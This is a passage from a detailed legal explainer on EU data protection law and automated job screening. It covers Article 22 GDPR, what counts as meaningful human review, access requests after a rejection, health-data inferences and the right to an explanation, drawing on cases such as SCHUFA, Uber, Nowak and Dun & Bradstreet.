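The hardest case is a recruiter who opens and confirms every recommendation, so that a person formally makes each decision. If the log shows that she confirmed all 240 recommended rejections in 20 minutes, she spent an average of five seconds on each, which is too little to read a CV. The Spanish guide by Galdon Clavell and colleagues states that human intervention is not significant if it only replicates the algorithm's decision, and that the process then counts as fully automated. SCHUFA supports the same conclusion, since the recruiter follows the score in all cases.

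However, a recruiter who always agrees with the tool may still have assessed the applicants herself. Suppose the vacancy is for a surgeon and the tool recommends rejecting 30 applicants who have no medical degree. A careful recruiter would reject all 30 even without the tool, so her agreement is weak evidence that she merely followed it. Agreement is stronger evidence of this where reasonable recruiters would differ, such as when choosing between applicants who scored 58 and 60.

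On the day of the SCHUFA judgment, Hamburg's data protection authority compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions, according to DataGuidance's legal news item *Hamburg*. This is one authority's opinion. Still, if dividing the work between two companies cannot avoid Article 22, it is hard to see why dividing it between a tool and an inattentive employee should.

### What makes human involvement meaningful

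The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined human involvement closely in April 2023, in a case that four drivers brought against Uber. Uber had deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud and told them that the decision was final. The drivers argued that software had made the decision. Uber replied that its software only flagged possible fraud and that its staff then investigated.

The drivers lost in the district court in 2021. According to *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, by the Dutch law firm De Clercq, Uber explained that a specialised team investigated each fraud signal using internal protocols and its own experience, and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. On that basis, the court found meaningful human intervention.

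The court of appeal did not accept Uber's protocols as sufficient proof of human involvement. The protocols required staff to consider other facts as well as the software's findings, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati. But Uber did not show how staff had influenced the decisions about three of the drivers, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted them or let them give their side. It ruled that those three decisions were solely automated and that Uber had breached Article 22. The fourth driver lost because they had attended a personal interview before Uber deactivated the account, which the court thought made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible.

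The trade publication TaxiPoint quotes the court's finding that the staff's contribution was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The reviewers had worked remotely from an office in Krakow, and Uber had not made their qualifications clear. *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a case note from Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, adds that the court rejected Uber's attempt to rely on having a "human in the loop".

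The two courts considered the same two-person review but reached opposite results, largely because the court of appeal wanted evidence of what the reviewers had done in each driver's case. Few employers could produce such evidence for an applicant whom their tool screened out at the first stage, because nobody interviewed her and there may be no record of anyone's reasons.

An employer could point out that, unlike rejected applicants, the drivers lost an existing source of income when Uber ended their contracts, which may have inclined the judges to examine the process closely. But this difference concerns how much the decision affected the drivers. Whether a reviewer had any influence on the decision is the same question for drivers and applicants.

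The reviewer first needs *authority*. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on this ruling and two related ones, cites the test in the European guidelines that the person must be authorised and competent to change the decision. A junior recruiter who can see a rejection but cannot reverse it fails this test. A recruiter who needs a director's approval for each reversal, but not for agreeing with the tool, probably fails it too. Competence includes knowing what the tool measures. Someone who thinks a score of 58 means "58% qualified", when it reflects similarity to past hires, cannot judge whether the score is wrong.

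She also needs the relevant *information*, and the Spanish guide requires her to have all that is available. A dashboard that shows a name, a score and a red label is not enough if she never opens the CV two clicks away. For a disabled applicant, the relevant material may be outside the recruitment software, for instance in an email to the personnel department that explains a gap or asks for more time on a test. A reviewer who sees the low test result but not the email will probably agree with the tool, even though the email would have removed her reason for agreeing.

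No rule sets a minimum time per application, but a reviewer who must take account of a CV needs enough time to read it. The log is often the best evidence of the time spent. If the employer allots one recruiter two hours to review 600 rejections, then regardless of the written procedure, each one gets an average of 12 seconds.

*Departures from the tool* show whether human review has any effect in practice. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) gives two reasons why people follow a computer's recommendation: it seems rational or infallible, and following it reduces their own responsibility. A recruiter who overrides a rejection and turns out to be wrong has to explain the decision, but one who accepts the rejection rarely does. Staff can therefore have full authority to override the tool and never do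 so.

The direction in which recruiters depart from the tool's recommendations also matters. Suppose they overrule the tool in 8% of all cases, but only to drop applicants it had recommended. The overall rate then hides the fact that the rate for rejected applicants is zero. An applicant or a supervisory authority should ask how many of the tool's rejections a person reversed.

Human involvement must come before the rejection takes effect. An employer that reads an application only after the applicant complains may be providing one of the safeguards that Article 22(3) requires for permitted automated decisions, but this does not make the original rejection a human decision.

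### Contractual necessity and large numbers of applicants

An automated rejection is lawful under Article 22 if one of the three exceptions in Article 22(2) applies. The exception that suits employers best covers decisions "necessary for entering into, or performance of, a contract" between the person and the controller. Read literally, it fits rejections badly, because turning an applicant down can hardly be necessary for entering into a contract with her.

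The Working Party nevertheless accepts that automated shortlisting can qualify. Its guidelines give the example of a popular business that receives tens of thousands of applications for an open position. The business may find it cannot identify suitable candidates in practice without first sifting out irrelevant applications by fully automated means. Automated decisions may then be necessary to draw up a shortlist, with the aim of entering into a contract with someone on it.

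The example helps employers, but it covers only exceptional numbers of applications. At three minutes each, a recruiter can read 100 applications in five hours, while 20,000 would take 1,000 hours, or about 25 working weeks. Most vacancies probably attract closer to 100. At that volume, automation saves an employer about half a day of work, which makes it convenient but not necessary.

The example is also about removing *irrelevant* applications, such as those from people without a legally required licence. A threshold that separates a score of 58 from 60 doesn't do this, because it compares people who may all be able to do the job. The employer would have to show why it needed to use the software to make the final decision to reject them, instead of using it to identify clear cases and leaving the others to a person.

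The guidelines state the general rule that an automated decision is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. In July 2023, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court of Justice similarly held that processing is necessary for performing a contract only if it is objectively indispensable and no workable, less intrusive alternative exists. The ruling does not directly decide what Article 22 means, because the Court was interpreting Article 6, which sets the general legal grounds for using personal data. But Article 22 has stricter rules, so it would be odd if the same phrase were easier to satisfy there.

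When the number of applications really is overwhelming, the employer has a stronger case and an applicant might not win. She might point out that the employer could have closed the vacancy earlier or asked more precise questions at the start. The employer could answer that closing early favours people who happen to see the advertisement first. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would change the necessity test, but it had not become law by December 2026.

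### Authorisation by law and explicit consent

Article 22(2)(b) allows automated decisions that EU or national law authorises. Recital 71 requires the authorisation to be express and mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion. A general power to recruit staff, or a general permission to process applicants' data, would not normally be enough. The AI Act does not provide this authorisation either, because its rules for high-risk recruitment systems impose duties and do not permit decisions that the GDPR forbids.

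The authorising law must also contain suitable safeguards. In SCHUFA, the Court said these include appropriate statistical procedures, measures to reduce errors and prevent discriminatory effects, and the same minimum rights as in Article 22(3). National law must respect the GDPR's general principles too, so a member state cannot declare that employers' interests always prevail.

The German law at issue in that case shows how precise an authorisation has to be. It regulated the use of a probability value about someone's future behaviour to decide on a contractual relationship with them. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it could authorise SCHUFA's scoring, because it covered the use of scores but not their creation. An employer might try to apply the law's general wording to job applicants. An employer that relies on this exception should be able to name the provision that authorises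 its decision, and an applicant can ask it to do so.

An employer cannot obtain valid explicit consent under Article 22(2)(c) by refusing applications from people who do not tick a consent box. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and under recital 42 it is not if the person has no genuine choice or cannot refuse without detriment. An applicant who must accept automated screening or lose the chance of the job has no genuine choice.

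In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the EDPB considers it problematic for employers to rely on the consent of current or future employees, because the imbalance of power makes that consent unlikely to be freely given. It accepts that consent can be valid in exceptional circumstances, if refusing has no adverse consequences at all.

For consent to be valid in hiring, applicants would need a real alternative to the tool. An employer could let each applicant choose between the tool and a person who reads the application by the same deadline and against the same criteria. It would then need to check that applicants who chose the person did equally well. If the person starts reading only after the tool has filled most of the interview places, refusing the tool puts applicants at a disadvantage, and consent to it is probably invalid. Applicants with disabilities may have a particular reason to avoid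 the tool, so they would be disadvantaged more.

The consent must also be explicit and specific. A sentence such as "by applying, you accept our privacy policy" is neither. The applicant has to know that she is agreeing to a decision made without human involvement. She can withdraw her consent at any time, although this does not make earlier processing unlawful.

An employer that cannot establish any of the exceptions cannot make the decision lawful by offering an appeal. The safeguards in Article 22(3) are additional conditions on automated decisions already permitted under the contract or consent exception.

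### The stricter rule for health data

Article 9's ban on using special category data, such as health data, covers most information about disability. The article does not name disability, but recital 35 counts it as health data. An exception is often available to employers for ordinary human handling of this information. For example, Article 9(2)(b) covers processing that is necessary for obligations under employment law, which may allow an employer to use the information to arrange an interpreter or extra time.

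Article 22(4) is much stricter about automated decisions. Even if contract, law or consent permits an automated decision, the employer must not base it on special category data unless the person has explicitly consented to the use of those data, or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. The employer must also have suitable safeguards in place. Article 22(4) does not include Article 9's exceptions for employment law and for data that a person has manifestly made public. An employer could perhaps read an applicant's public post about her illness without breaching Article 9, but could not let a tool reject her automatically because of it.

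An employer with 30,000 applicants and a good argument from contractual necessity might be able to justify automated sifting by qualifications, but not letting the tool count a mention of depression against someone, however many people had applied. For that, the employer would need a specific law allowing it or explicit consent, which applicants can seldom give freely. In private hiring, this comes close to a ban on automated rejections based on health data.

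Employers seldom ask a tool to score health directly, so the rule's practical reach depends on inferences. The Working Party's guidelines explain that profiling can create special category data from data that were not sensitive. They give the example of someone's food purchases, which may reveal their state of health when combined with information about the food's quality and energy content.

The Court of Justice has since read Article 9 in the same broad way. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, it held that the name of a person's partner was sensitive because readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation from it. In the dispute with Meta, it added that the prohibition applies even if the revealed information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. In a 2024 German case, it classed an online pharmacy's data on orders for non-prescription medicines as health data. Customers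 might have been buying for someone else, but the Court required only a certain degree of probability that the medicines were for them.

None of these cases involved a hiring tool, and none established how probable an inference must be. If a very weak link were enough, nearly everything in a CV would be health data, since age and occupation also predict illness. The following classification is therefore a reasoned estimate:

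| What the tool uses or produces | Probably health data? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Job dates with a two-year gap | No, by themselves | People also stop work to study, raise children or look for a new job |
| The same dates and a line in the cover letter about treatment | Yes | The letter explains the gap |
| A scholarship for disabled students | Yes | Recipients normally have a disability |
| Membership of a disability charity | Uncertain | Many members are relatives or supporters |
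| A record of extra time on a test | Usually | Employers mostly grant it because of an impairment |
| A low score for eye contact or fluency | Uncertain | Nerves or a poor connection can have the same effect, unless the tool links the score to a condition |
| A generated comment such as "possible health problems" | Yes, even if mistaken | It makes a claim about the applicant's health |

Article 9's special categories include biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. A tool that scores facial expressions does not necessarily identify anybody, so a recording is not special category data merely because it shows a face. A face or voice recording may be special category data if it reveals a facial palsy or a speech impairment.

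Even where health data are present, the employer can argue that the decision was not *based* on them and that the model looked at skills and experience. A language model may receive the whole CV, including the scholarship, and produce a score with no explanation. The employer's statement is then weak evidence, because the employer may not know what influenced the score. Any reasons the model writes may not describe how it reached the result either. As with a gap, scoring the CV again without the scholarship would be a better test, if repeated often enough to rule out random variation.

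The applicant with the gap has a serious argument under Article 22(4) if she mentioned her treatment in the cover letter and the tool processed the letter. The employer cannot defend against it by citing the large number of applicants. If the tool received only the dates and gave her fewer points for fewer years of work, it probably used no health data. Her rejection can still be a prohibited automated decision under Article 22(1), and a rule that penalises gaps can still be indirect discrimination, even if the employer did not know why she was away.

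## Making an access request after a rejection

On 3 March, two days after the rejection, the applicant who scored 58 emails the employer to request her data under Article 15. The reply may be her first evidence of whether a person read her application.

The request needs no particular form. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2023), an applicant can write that she wants to know what information the employer holds about her, without mentioning the GDPR. She doesn't have to give a reason either. In one of the EDPB's examples, a former employer must hand over the data even though the dismissed employee wants it as evidence for a lawsuit against that employer. The first copy is free.

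### Whom to ask and how to prove identity

The applicant should send her request to the employer first, using the data protection address in its privacy notice if there is one. A request also counts if she sends it to another official contact address or to her regular contact person, which plausibly includes the recruiter who handled her application. The employer has to search its vendor's systems as well as its own, so the reply should include the score and the parsed CV.

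A separate request to the vendor makes sense if the vendor might also be using her data for its own purposes. The web address of the application page often shows who the vendor is. If it doesn't, the employer has to tell her. The Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service that people can ask for the names of the recipients of their data, unless the controller cannot identify them or the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. If she already knows the vendor's name, writing to both companies on the same day can save her a month. The vendor may reply that it is only a processor and refer her back to the employer, but she will then have a written statement of its role to compare with the employer's.

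The employer can ask for proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts about who is writing. An applicant with an account on the employer's careers site can usually confirm who she is by logging in or by entering a code sent to the email address on her CV. The EDPB considers a copy of an identity card generally inappropriate, but accepts that one may be justified for sensitive data such as medical information. If the employer has good grounds to insist on a copy, she can black out details it does not need, such as the photo and serial number. She can avoid most of these checks by writing from the email address she applied with and quoting the vacancy reference. A lawyer, trade union or disability organisation can also make the request for her, but should expect to show written authority.

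### What counts as the applicant's data

An employer may return the CV but regard the score and the recruiter's comments as its own property. The Court of Justice dealt with a similar argument in a case about a professional exam. Peter Nowak, who had repeatedly failed an exam set by Ireland's Institute of Chartered Accountants, asked the institute for all the personal data it held about him. It sent him 17 items but withheld his exam script because it did not consider the script personal data, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-434/16, Nowak*.

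The Court of Justice's *Judgment in Case C-434/16 Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017) established that a candidate's written exam answers and any comments the examiner makes on them are the candidate's personal data. The answers show what the candidate knows and how he thinks, the comments record the examiner's opinion of his performance, and both can affect his chances of entering a profession. The comments are his personal data even though they are also information about the examiner.

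*Nowak* concerned the directive that preceded the GDPR, but its reasoning carries over easily to hiring. Test answers and recorded interviews correspond to the exam script, and a score or a recruiter's note corresponds to the examiner's comments. The EDPB applies *Nowak* to a job interview in which a personnel officer types notes on a computer. The applicant is entitled to the notes, including subjective remarks about their behaviour, unless national law validly provides an exemption. The EDPB says the right of access also covers data that an organisation has inferred about someone, and lists "algorithmic results" as an example.

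Under *Nowak*, exam questions are not the candidate's personal data, so an applicant may get her answers to a test without the test itself. In an earlier case about Dutch residence permits, the Court held that an official's legal analysis was not personal data, although the facts about the applicant within it were. An employer could use that ruling to withhold a lawyer's memo on whether its screening is lawful, but it would be a poor reason to withhold an assessment of the applicant. *Nowak* also held that the right to correct inaccurate data does not let a candidate change wrong answers after the exam. A rejected applicant can use Article 16 to correct a misread employment date, but not to raise a score from 58 to 60 just because she thinks she deserved it.

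### What a "copy" is

The GDPR entitles her to a "copy" of her data, but lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant the documents themselves. In *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (C-487/21), a man had asked the credit agency CRIF for copies of emails and database extracts that contained his data, but CRIF sent him a summary. The Court of Justice held in May 2023 that a copy is a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all the data, which does not always require the original document. According to Mondaq's *Some useful clarifications on right of access under GDPR*, the person can have extracts, or even entire documents, if they are essential for exercising her rights effectively, though the organisation may have to anonymise the parts about other people.

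The Court said that the context of data is essential to understanding them when an organisation has generated them from other data or has drawn information from an empty field. A screening tool may do both when an applicant has a two-year gap in her CV. If the employer's reply contains only "relevant experience: 4 years", she cannot check the figure without the employment dates used to calculate it, and she cannot see how the tool treated the gap. She therefore has a good argument for an extract from her candidate record that shows the dates, the gap and the result together.

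Some employers may still rely on the EDPB's guidelines, adopted five weeks before the judgment, which allow them to compile the data instead of copying documents. A compilation can still be enough unless the applicant needs the document to understand or check the data. The EDPB's *2024 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2025), a review of how organisations handle access requests, repeats the Court's test and criticises organisations that never provide extracts or documents.

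### What to ask for

The applicant should first ask for all her personal data, then list particular items after the word "including". The employer could read a list on its own as limiting the request to those items. But if she lists nothing, the employer may ask what she wants, which can delay the reply. The GDPR allows that question only where an organisation processes a large quantity of data about the person, yet the EDPB found that some organisations ask it by default.

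A model list for a rejected applicant would cover:

1. *Application data:* her CV, cover letter and form answers, both as she submitted them and as the parser recorded them, with any text the employer sent to a language model.
2. *Scores:* the overall score, the score for each criterion or test, and any threshold the employer applied.
3. *Ranks:* her position at each stage and the number of applicants in the ranking.
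4. *Inferred traits:* labels, predictions, personality ratings and generated comments, including anything about her health.
5. *Tests and interviews:* answers, response times, recordings, transcripts and records of any adjustments.
6. *Recruiters' notes:* comments in the recruitment software, and emails or chat messages about her.
7. *Access logs:* when staff opened her application, for what purpose, and what they did with it.
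8. *Purposes and recipients:* what the employer used each kind of data for, and the name of every company that received it.
9. *Sources:* where the employer obtained any data that she did not provide.
10. *Retention periods:* how long it will keep each kind of data, and the event from which it counts.
11. *The decision:* whether the rejection was solely automated and, if so, meaningful information about the logic involved.

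Some items on the list may not be her personal data. The threshold of 60 and the total of 400 applicants are facts about the hiring round, but her score of 58 and rank of 212 mean little without them, so she can argue that she needs them as context, on the reasoning in C-487/21. It is also unclear how much detail the explanation in the last item must contain.

The access logs may be the most useful records for showing whether a person took part in the decision. In *Pankki S*, a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the Court of Justice held that people can find out when and why an organisation's staff consulted their data. They can learn the employees' names only if this is essential to exercising their rights effectively, and the employees' rights must also be taken into account. An applicant seldom needs the names. If the log has no entry between the tool's scoring of her application and the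 rejection email, that would be strong evidence that nobody opened it.

She should also ask the employer to tell her if it holds nothing under a heading. Otherwise, she cannot tell whether a record never existed or the employer forgot to look for it.

A rejected applicant can learn that she came 212th, but Article 15 doesn't entitle her to other applicants' files, such as the CVs or scores of the 211 people ahead of her. General information about the employer's business or a vendor's product falls outside the right unless it is inseparable from her own data or forms part of the required explanation. She also can't obtain information that nobody recorded, or data the employer deleted before her request arrived.

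### Asking for an accessible format

Employers must make the reply intelligible and easily accessible, and take account of any needs they know the applicant has. The EDPB mentions visually impaired people and people with cognitive disabilities, and suggests explaining the data orally where that would help. If the data consist of codes, the employer may have to supply a key to them.

If she makes the request by email, the reply should come in a commonly used electronic form unless she asks for something else. A PDF qualifies, but some PDFs are only images of pages, which a screen reader cannot read. It is safer for her to ask for a document with selectable text and proper headings, tables as a spreadsheet, and a transcript with every recording. The transcript should not replace the recording, because her voice is itself personal data.

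Several supervisory authorities told the EDPB that controllers did not always consider accessibility needs. One authority found that 70% of the organisations it surveyed would not answer a request orally, because they could not confirm who was on the phone. The other 30% would if the caller gave several identifiers, such as a client number. An applicant who needs an oral reply could therefore write to ask for one and suggest how the organisation could confirm her identity during the call.

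### Whether to mention a disability

Most applicants are better off leaving the disability out of the request. Access does not depend on it, and mentioning it gives the employer new health data, which may stay on file for a long time. The EDPB found that some organisations keep access requests indefinitely or store them with the person's other records, such as an applicant's file. In the Netherlands alone, retention periods ranged from six months to 20 years. If the employer's recruiters can see the request in the applicant's file when she next applies, they will learn about a condition she had chosen not to disclose.

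A disabled applicant can usually get the accommodation she needs by describing it, without naming her condition. "Please send text that works with a screen reader" suggests a visual impairment but includes no diagnosis or medical history. To find out whether the tool made inferences about her health, she can ask for "any data about my health, including inferences" without confirming whether any inference is right.

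She has two good reasons to say more about her impairment. First, she may already have told the employer about it, perhaps in an email to the personnel department asking for extra time on a test. That email could be missing from the recruitment software, so she should give its date and recipient to help the employer find it, but she need not repeat what it said. Second, the employer may need to know more about the impairment to provide the information in a form she can use.

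In an equality claim, by contrast, she will normally have to reveal the disability to explain why the treatment was discriminatory, but she can do that in a separate letter after she has seen the data. Disclosing it in the access request would not change what the employer knew when it rejected her, and that knowledge can matter in a claim of direct discrimination.

### The timetable

The employer must answer without undue delay, and at the latest within one month of receiving the request. If the request arrives on 3 March, the deadline is 3 April, or the next working day if that is a weekend or public holiday. The employer can extend the deadline by up to two months, to 3 June, if the complexity or number of requests makes it necessary, but it must tell the applicant about the extension and the reasons for it by 3 April. The EDPB does not consider a request complex merely because answering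 it takes a lot of work.

The response period can also pause while the employer waits for necessary proof of identity, provided the employer asked for it promptly. If the employer asks on 5 March and the applicant answers on 12 March, the deadline could move by a week, to 10 April.

In Germany, an applicant making an access request also faces a deadline for any discrimination claim. The General Equal Treatment Act gives her two months from receiving the rejection to claim compensation from the employer in writing, unless a collective agreement sets a different period. She then has three months to sue, starting from the date she makes that claim.

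| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The rejection arrives, and Germany's two-month period normally begins |
| 3 March | The employer receives the access request |
| 3 April | Last day for the reply, or for notice of an extension |
| 30 April | Last safe day for the employer to receive a written compensation claim in Germany |
| 3 June | Last day for the reply if the employer uses the full extension |
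| 30 July | Last day to sue if the employer received the claim on 30 April |

The two months end on 1 May, a public holiday in Germany, and it would be unwise to rely on the rules for holidays. A reply on 3 April leaves her almost four weeks to decide whether to claim, but a reply on 3 June comes a month too late. If she suspects discrimination and has received nothing by late April, she should send the claim anyway. The claim does not have to prove discrimination, and sending it near the end of the period makes the deadline to sue later. In the timetable above, she would still have eight weeks before that deadline to study even the latest permissible reply.

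She may have more time than this, but she should not rely on it. In *Bulicke*, a 2010 case about a job advertisement in Hamburg, the Court of Justice accepted the two-month limit provided that its starting point did not make claims excessively difficult. Germany's Federal Labour Court has since held that the period cannot begin until the applicant knows of the disadvantage. An applicant who first learns from the employer's reply that the tool penalised her gap could argue that her two months began then. The employer would answer that she already suspected this on 1 March. Other member states have their own time limits, which she should check before sending the request.

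### Stopping the employer from deleting the data

The GDPR sets no fixed retention period for job applications, but it requires employers to delete them once there is no good reason to keep them. An employer might delete a video interview within weeks. Once an access request has arrived, the employer must not delete data to avoid disclosing them, even if it should have deleted them already. In one of the EDPB's examples, an employer discovers while answering a request that it has kept an old application for too long. It has to provide the data first and delete them afterwards.

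That protects the data only until the employer replies. To preserve them for longer, she can use Article 18(1)(c), which applies when the employer no longer needs the data but she needs them to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. The employer must then "restrict" the data. It can still store them, but without her consent it can use them for little beyond legal claims or protecting another person's rights. It must also tell her before lifting the restriction.

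It makes sense for the email of 3 March to include one sentence asking the employer to restrict the data instead of deleting them once it no longer needs them, because the applicant may need them for a legal claim. The disadvantage is that the employer learns she is considering a claim and may involve its lawyers before replying. For an applicant who seriously suspects discrimination, losing the evidence is usually the greater risk. A copy in her own inbox does not fully replace the employer's records, because it may be incomplete and the employer may dispute where it came from.

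Article 18 covers only her own data. It does not oblige the employer to keep the other applicants' scores or the version of the tool it used in March. If the vendor updates the model in May, rescoring her CV with the gap filled in would test a different model from the one used to reject her.

### What applicants receive in practice

The EDPB's review is the broadest evidence on how organisations respond to access requests, though it isn't limited to employers that are hiring. Thirty supervisory authorities took part during 2024, and 1,185 organisations answered their questionnaire. About two thirds of the authorities rated compliance between average and high. Organisations that received many requests tended to do better because they had procedures for them. But about 74% of organisations reported ten or fewer in 2023, and the authorities suspected that some organisations had received more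 without recognising them.

Compliance with access requests is probably worse than the ratings suggest. The authorities had contacted 13,893 organisations, but answering was often voluntary, and organisations that ignore access requests are also likely to ignore a questionnaire about them.

Several failings the authorities found would matter to a rejected applicant. Some organisations searched only their main databases, and one said it did not provide internal communications about the person. Others deleted short-lived data after receiving the request but before copying it. Many named only categories of recipients, such as "service providers", or sent their general privacy policy instead of details about the person who had asked.

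A good reply can reveal why an applicant was rejected. In April 2026, the trade news site PPC Land reported on Amanda Lamont, a recruitment specialist who had completed six hours of interviews and a case study without getting any feedback. After waiting a few months, she made an access request to the company, which she identified as Zalando. It took the full month to reply. By her account, the records showed that everyone on the interview panel had voted yes, but she was rejected because a director, who had also voted yes, had added a note expressing concern that she had gone on to work at a start-up instead of another well-known company.

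The account comes from her own LinkedIn post, so it gives only one side. It also concerns a decision made by people, and the records were unusually informative because someone had written down the reason. A tool that rejects an applicant at the first stage may record only a number. Still, a standard rejection email would not have revealed the director's note. In Germany, an applicant who suspects discrimination could not safely wait a few months as Lamont did.

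Lamont did the same with three organisations. One included Slack messages that mentioned her, while another left out some messages she expected to see, which she noticed because she knew about recruitment. An applicant without that experience can check the reply against their original list and write back about any item the employer has not addressed. The EDPB treats such a message as a reminder of the first, unanswered request, so the employer cannot dismiss it as a repeat.

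## Judging the employer's explanation of how the tool worked

On 3 April, the employer answers the applicant who scored 58. It confirms that no person read her application before the rejection and adds one sentence about the tool: "Our system assesses each candidate's overall fit using a range of factors." She has good grounds to say Article 22 covers her rejection, but she still can't tell whether the two-year gap in her CV contributed to it.

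Article 15(1)(h) GDPR entitles her to more than this. If she asks, the employer must tell her that it made an automated decision about her and give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing for her. The consequences are usually easy to state. Here, a score below 60 leads to automatic rejection. Lawyers have argued much more about what the employer must disclose about the logic.

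They have also argued about which decisions the provision covers, because it requires the employer to give this information "at least" for decisions that fall under Article 22. Metikoš contrasts the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which limited the right to Article 22 decisions, with the Austrian data protection authority, which granted a request in 2020 even though the decision was not solely automated. Given the employer's admission, the applicant does not need to argue this point.

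### The dispute over a right to explanation

The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of a decision only in recital 71, which is not binding. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that no such right existed. As Metikoš summarises it, they thought Article 15(1)(h) covered only what an organisation could say before it made a decision, namely how the system works in general. The wording partly supports this reading, because Articles 13 and 14 use the same phrase for the notice people receive when an organisation collects their data, before there is any decision to explain.

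On this reading, the employer could satisfy Article 15(1)(h) by telling every applicant that the tool considers skills, experience and career continuity, without telling this applicant why she scored 58.

Other academics replied that the right to contest a decision would be of little use to someone who did not know the grounds for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Selbst and Powles (2017) thought the question was badly framed, because the GDPR's rights together required an explanation in practice. It also reports a different objection by Edwards and Veale (2017), that an account of what influenced a decision can be accurate but mean little, because it may give the person no way to challenge the result or correct the data.

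For years it was uncertain whether people had a right to an explanation. In *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?*, Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards (2019) still wrote of an "alleged" right, and worried that hiring tools built in the United States might not provide for it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) still describes scholars as divided over whether there is a limited "right to be informed" or a full right to explanation. For EU courts, however, a judgment of 27 February 2025 settled that the right exists, though it is less clear how much detail the right requires.

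### What the Court of Justice decided in 2025

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case (2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK in the judgment. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet that had found her insufficiently creditworthy.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her anything more. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" to produce her score. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this explanation did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score.

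CK won that case but received no further information. When she tried to enforce the ruling, the City of Vienna decided that the company had already done enough. She challenged this decision before the Vienna Administrative Court, which noticed that the score Dun & Bradstreet had sent her indicated very good credit, even though the assessment actually used for the contract had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The information therefore seemed to be wrong as well as vague.

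The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced in their case. It reasoned mainly, as Wachter's critics had, that someone who does not understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively express her view of it or contest it.

The explanation must cover the procedure and principles that the organisation "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the specific result. The person must be able to tell which of their data it used. The Court added that the explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, so neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. An organisation cannot avoid giving an explanation by saying that its system is too complicated.

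For profiling like that in CK's case, the Court suggested that a national court could find it sufficient for the organisation to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have changed the result. This suits an applicant well, because she mostly wants to know what kept her from the next stage.

She can also rely on the words "actually applied". A vendor's brochure describes what its product can do, but the employer may have switched some features off and added its own rules. If the reply describes a favourable assessment and the tool rejected her anyway, the employer has to explain the difference, as Dun & Bradstreet had to for CK's two results.

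The Court of Justice left open how much numerical detail an explanation must contain. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had drawn up a minimum list: CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the answer. The Court did not adopt these requirements. It ruled out the "mere communication" of a formula. That leaves room for a formula with a readable explanation, but a national court could also accept an answer with no formula. To check whether the underlying data are correct, CK has to rely on her general right to a copy of her data.

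National courts have begun to apply the judgment. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 28 May 2025 an Austrian court ordered a credit agency to supply compliant information within four weeks. Article 86 of the AI Act also contains a right to explanation, and *Déjà vu?*, which compares the Act with EU data protection law, describes it as complementary.

### When the employer says the method is a trade secret

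The employer may reply that the vendor treats its scoring method as confidential. Under the Trade Secrets Directive, information is a trade secret only if it is not generally known in the field, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Some of a vendor's methods will meet this test, but a threshold that the employer chose for one vacancy seems less likely to.

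The employer cannot decide for itself to withhold the explanation, even to protect a real trade secret. The Court of Justice held that a controller that considers the information protected must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to information that contains other people's data, such as the scores of competing applicants. A court can allow full or partial disclosure to the applicant, as far as she needs it for an effective remedy.

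An Austrian law generally excluded access when it would endanger a business or trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR because the competing interests must be balanced case by case, so a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

For this applicant, the balance should favour disclosing the gap deduction. A competitor would learn very little from knowing that a two-year gap lowered one person's score by eight points. The vendor has a better case for protecting a full table of weights for hundreds of skills, which might have taken years to develop and which the applicant doesn't need in order to understand her own result. An employer could also argue that applicants who know the rules will write their CVs to suit them. That concern is reasonable for keyword lists, but an honest applicant can't remove a gap from their work history.

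The judgment requires the employer to take its vendor's secrets to an authority, but an employer that refuses to explain the tool will probably not do so until the applicant complains.

### What Uber and Ola had to disclose

Two years before the Court of Justice's judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with similar arguments from two ride-hailing companies, Uber and Ola. Drivers for each company had brought a case about transparency, and the court decided both on the same day as its ruling on deactivated accounts. Most of the drivers worked in the United Kingdom.

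The Uber drivers wanted to know how the company matched passengers with drivers, set fares and calculated drivers' average ratings. The Ola drivers asked about their "fraud probability scores", their earnings profiles and how the company allocated rides.

The drivers had obtained little from the district court in 2021. The court ordered Uber to disclose anonymised data behind their ratings but refused their other specific requests, including the one about pricing, according to *March 2021*, a summary by the labour-law information service WageIndicator. EU Law Analysis (2021), an academic blog, reports that the court thought the drivers had not adequately explained why the matching system affected them significantly.

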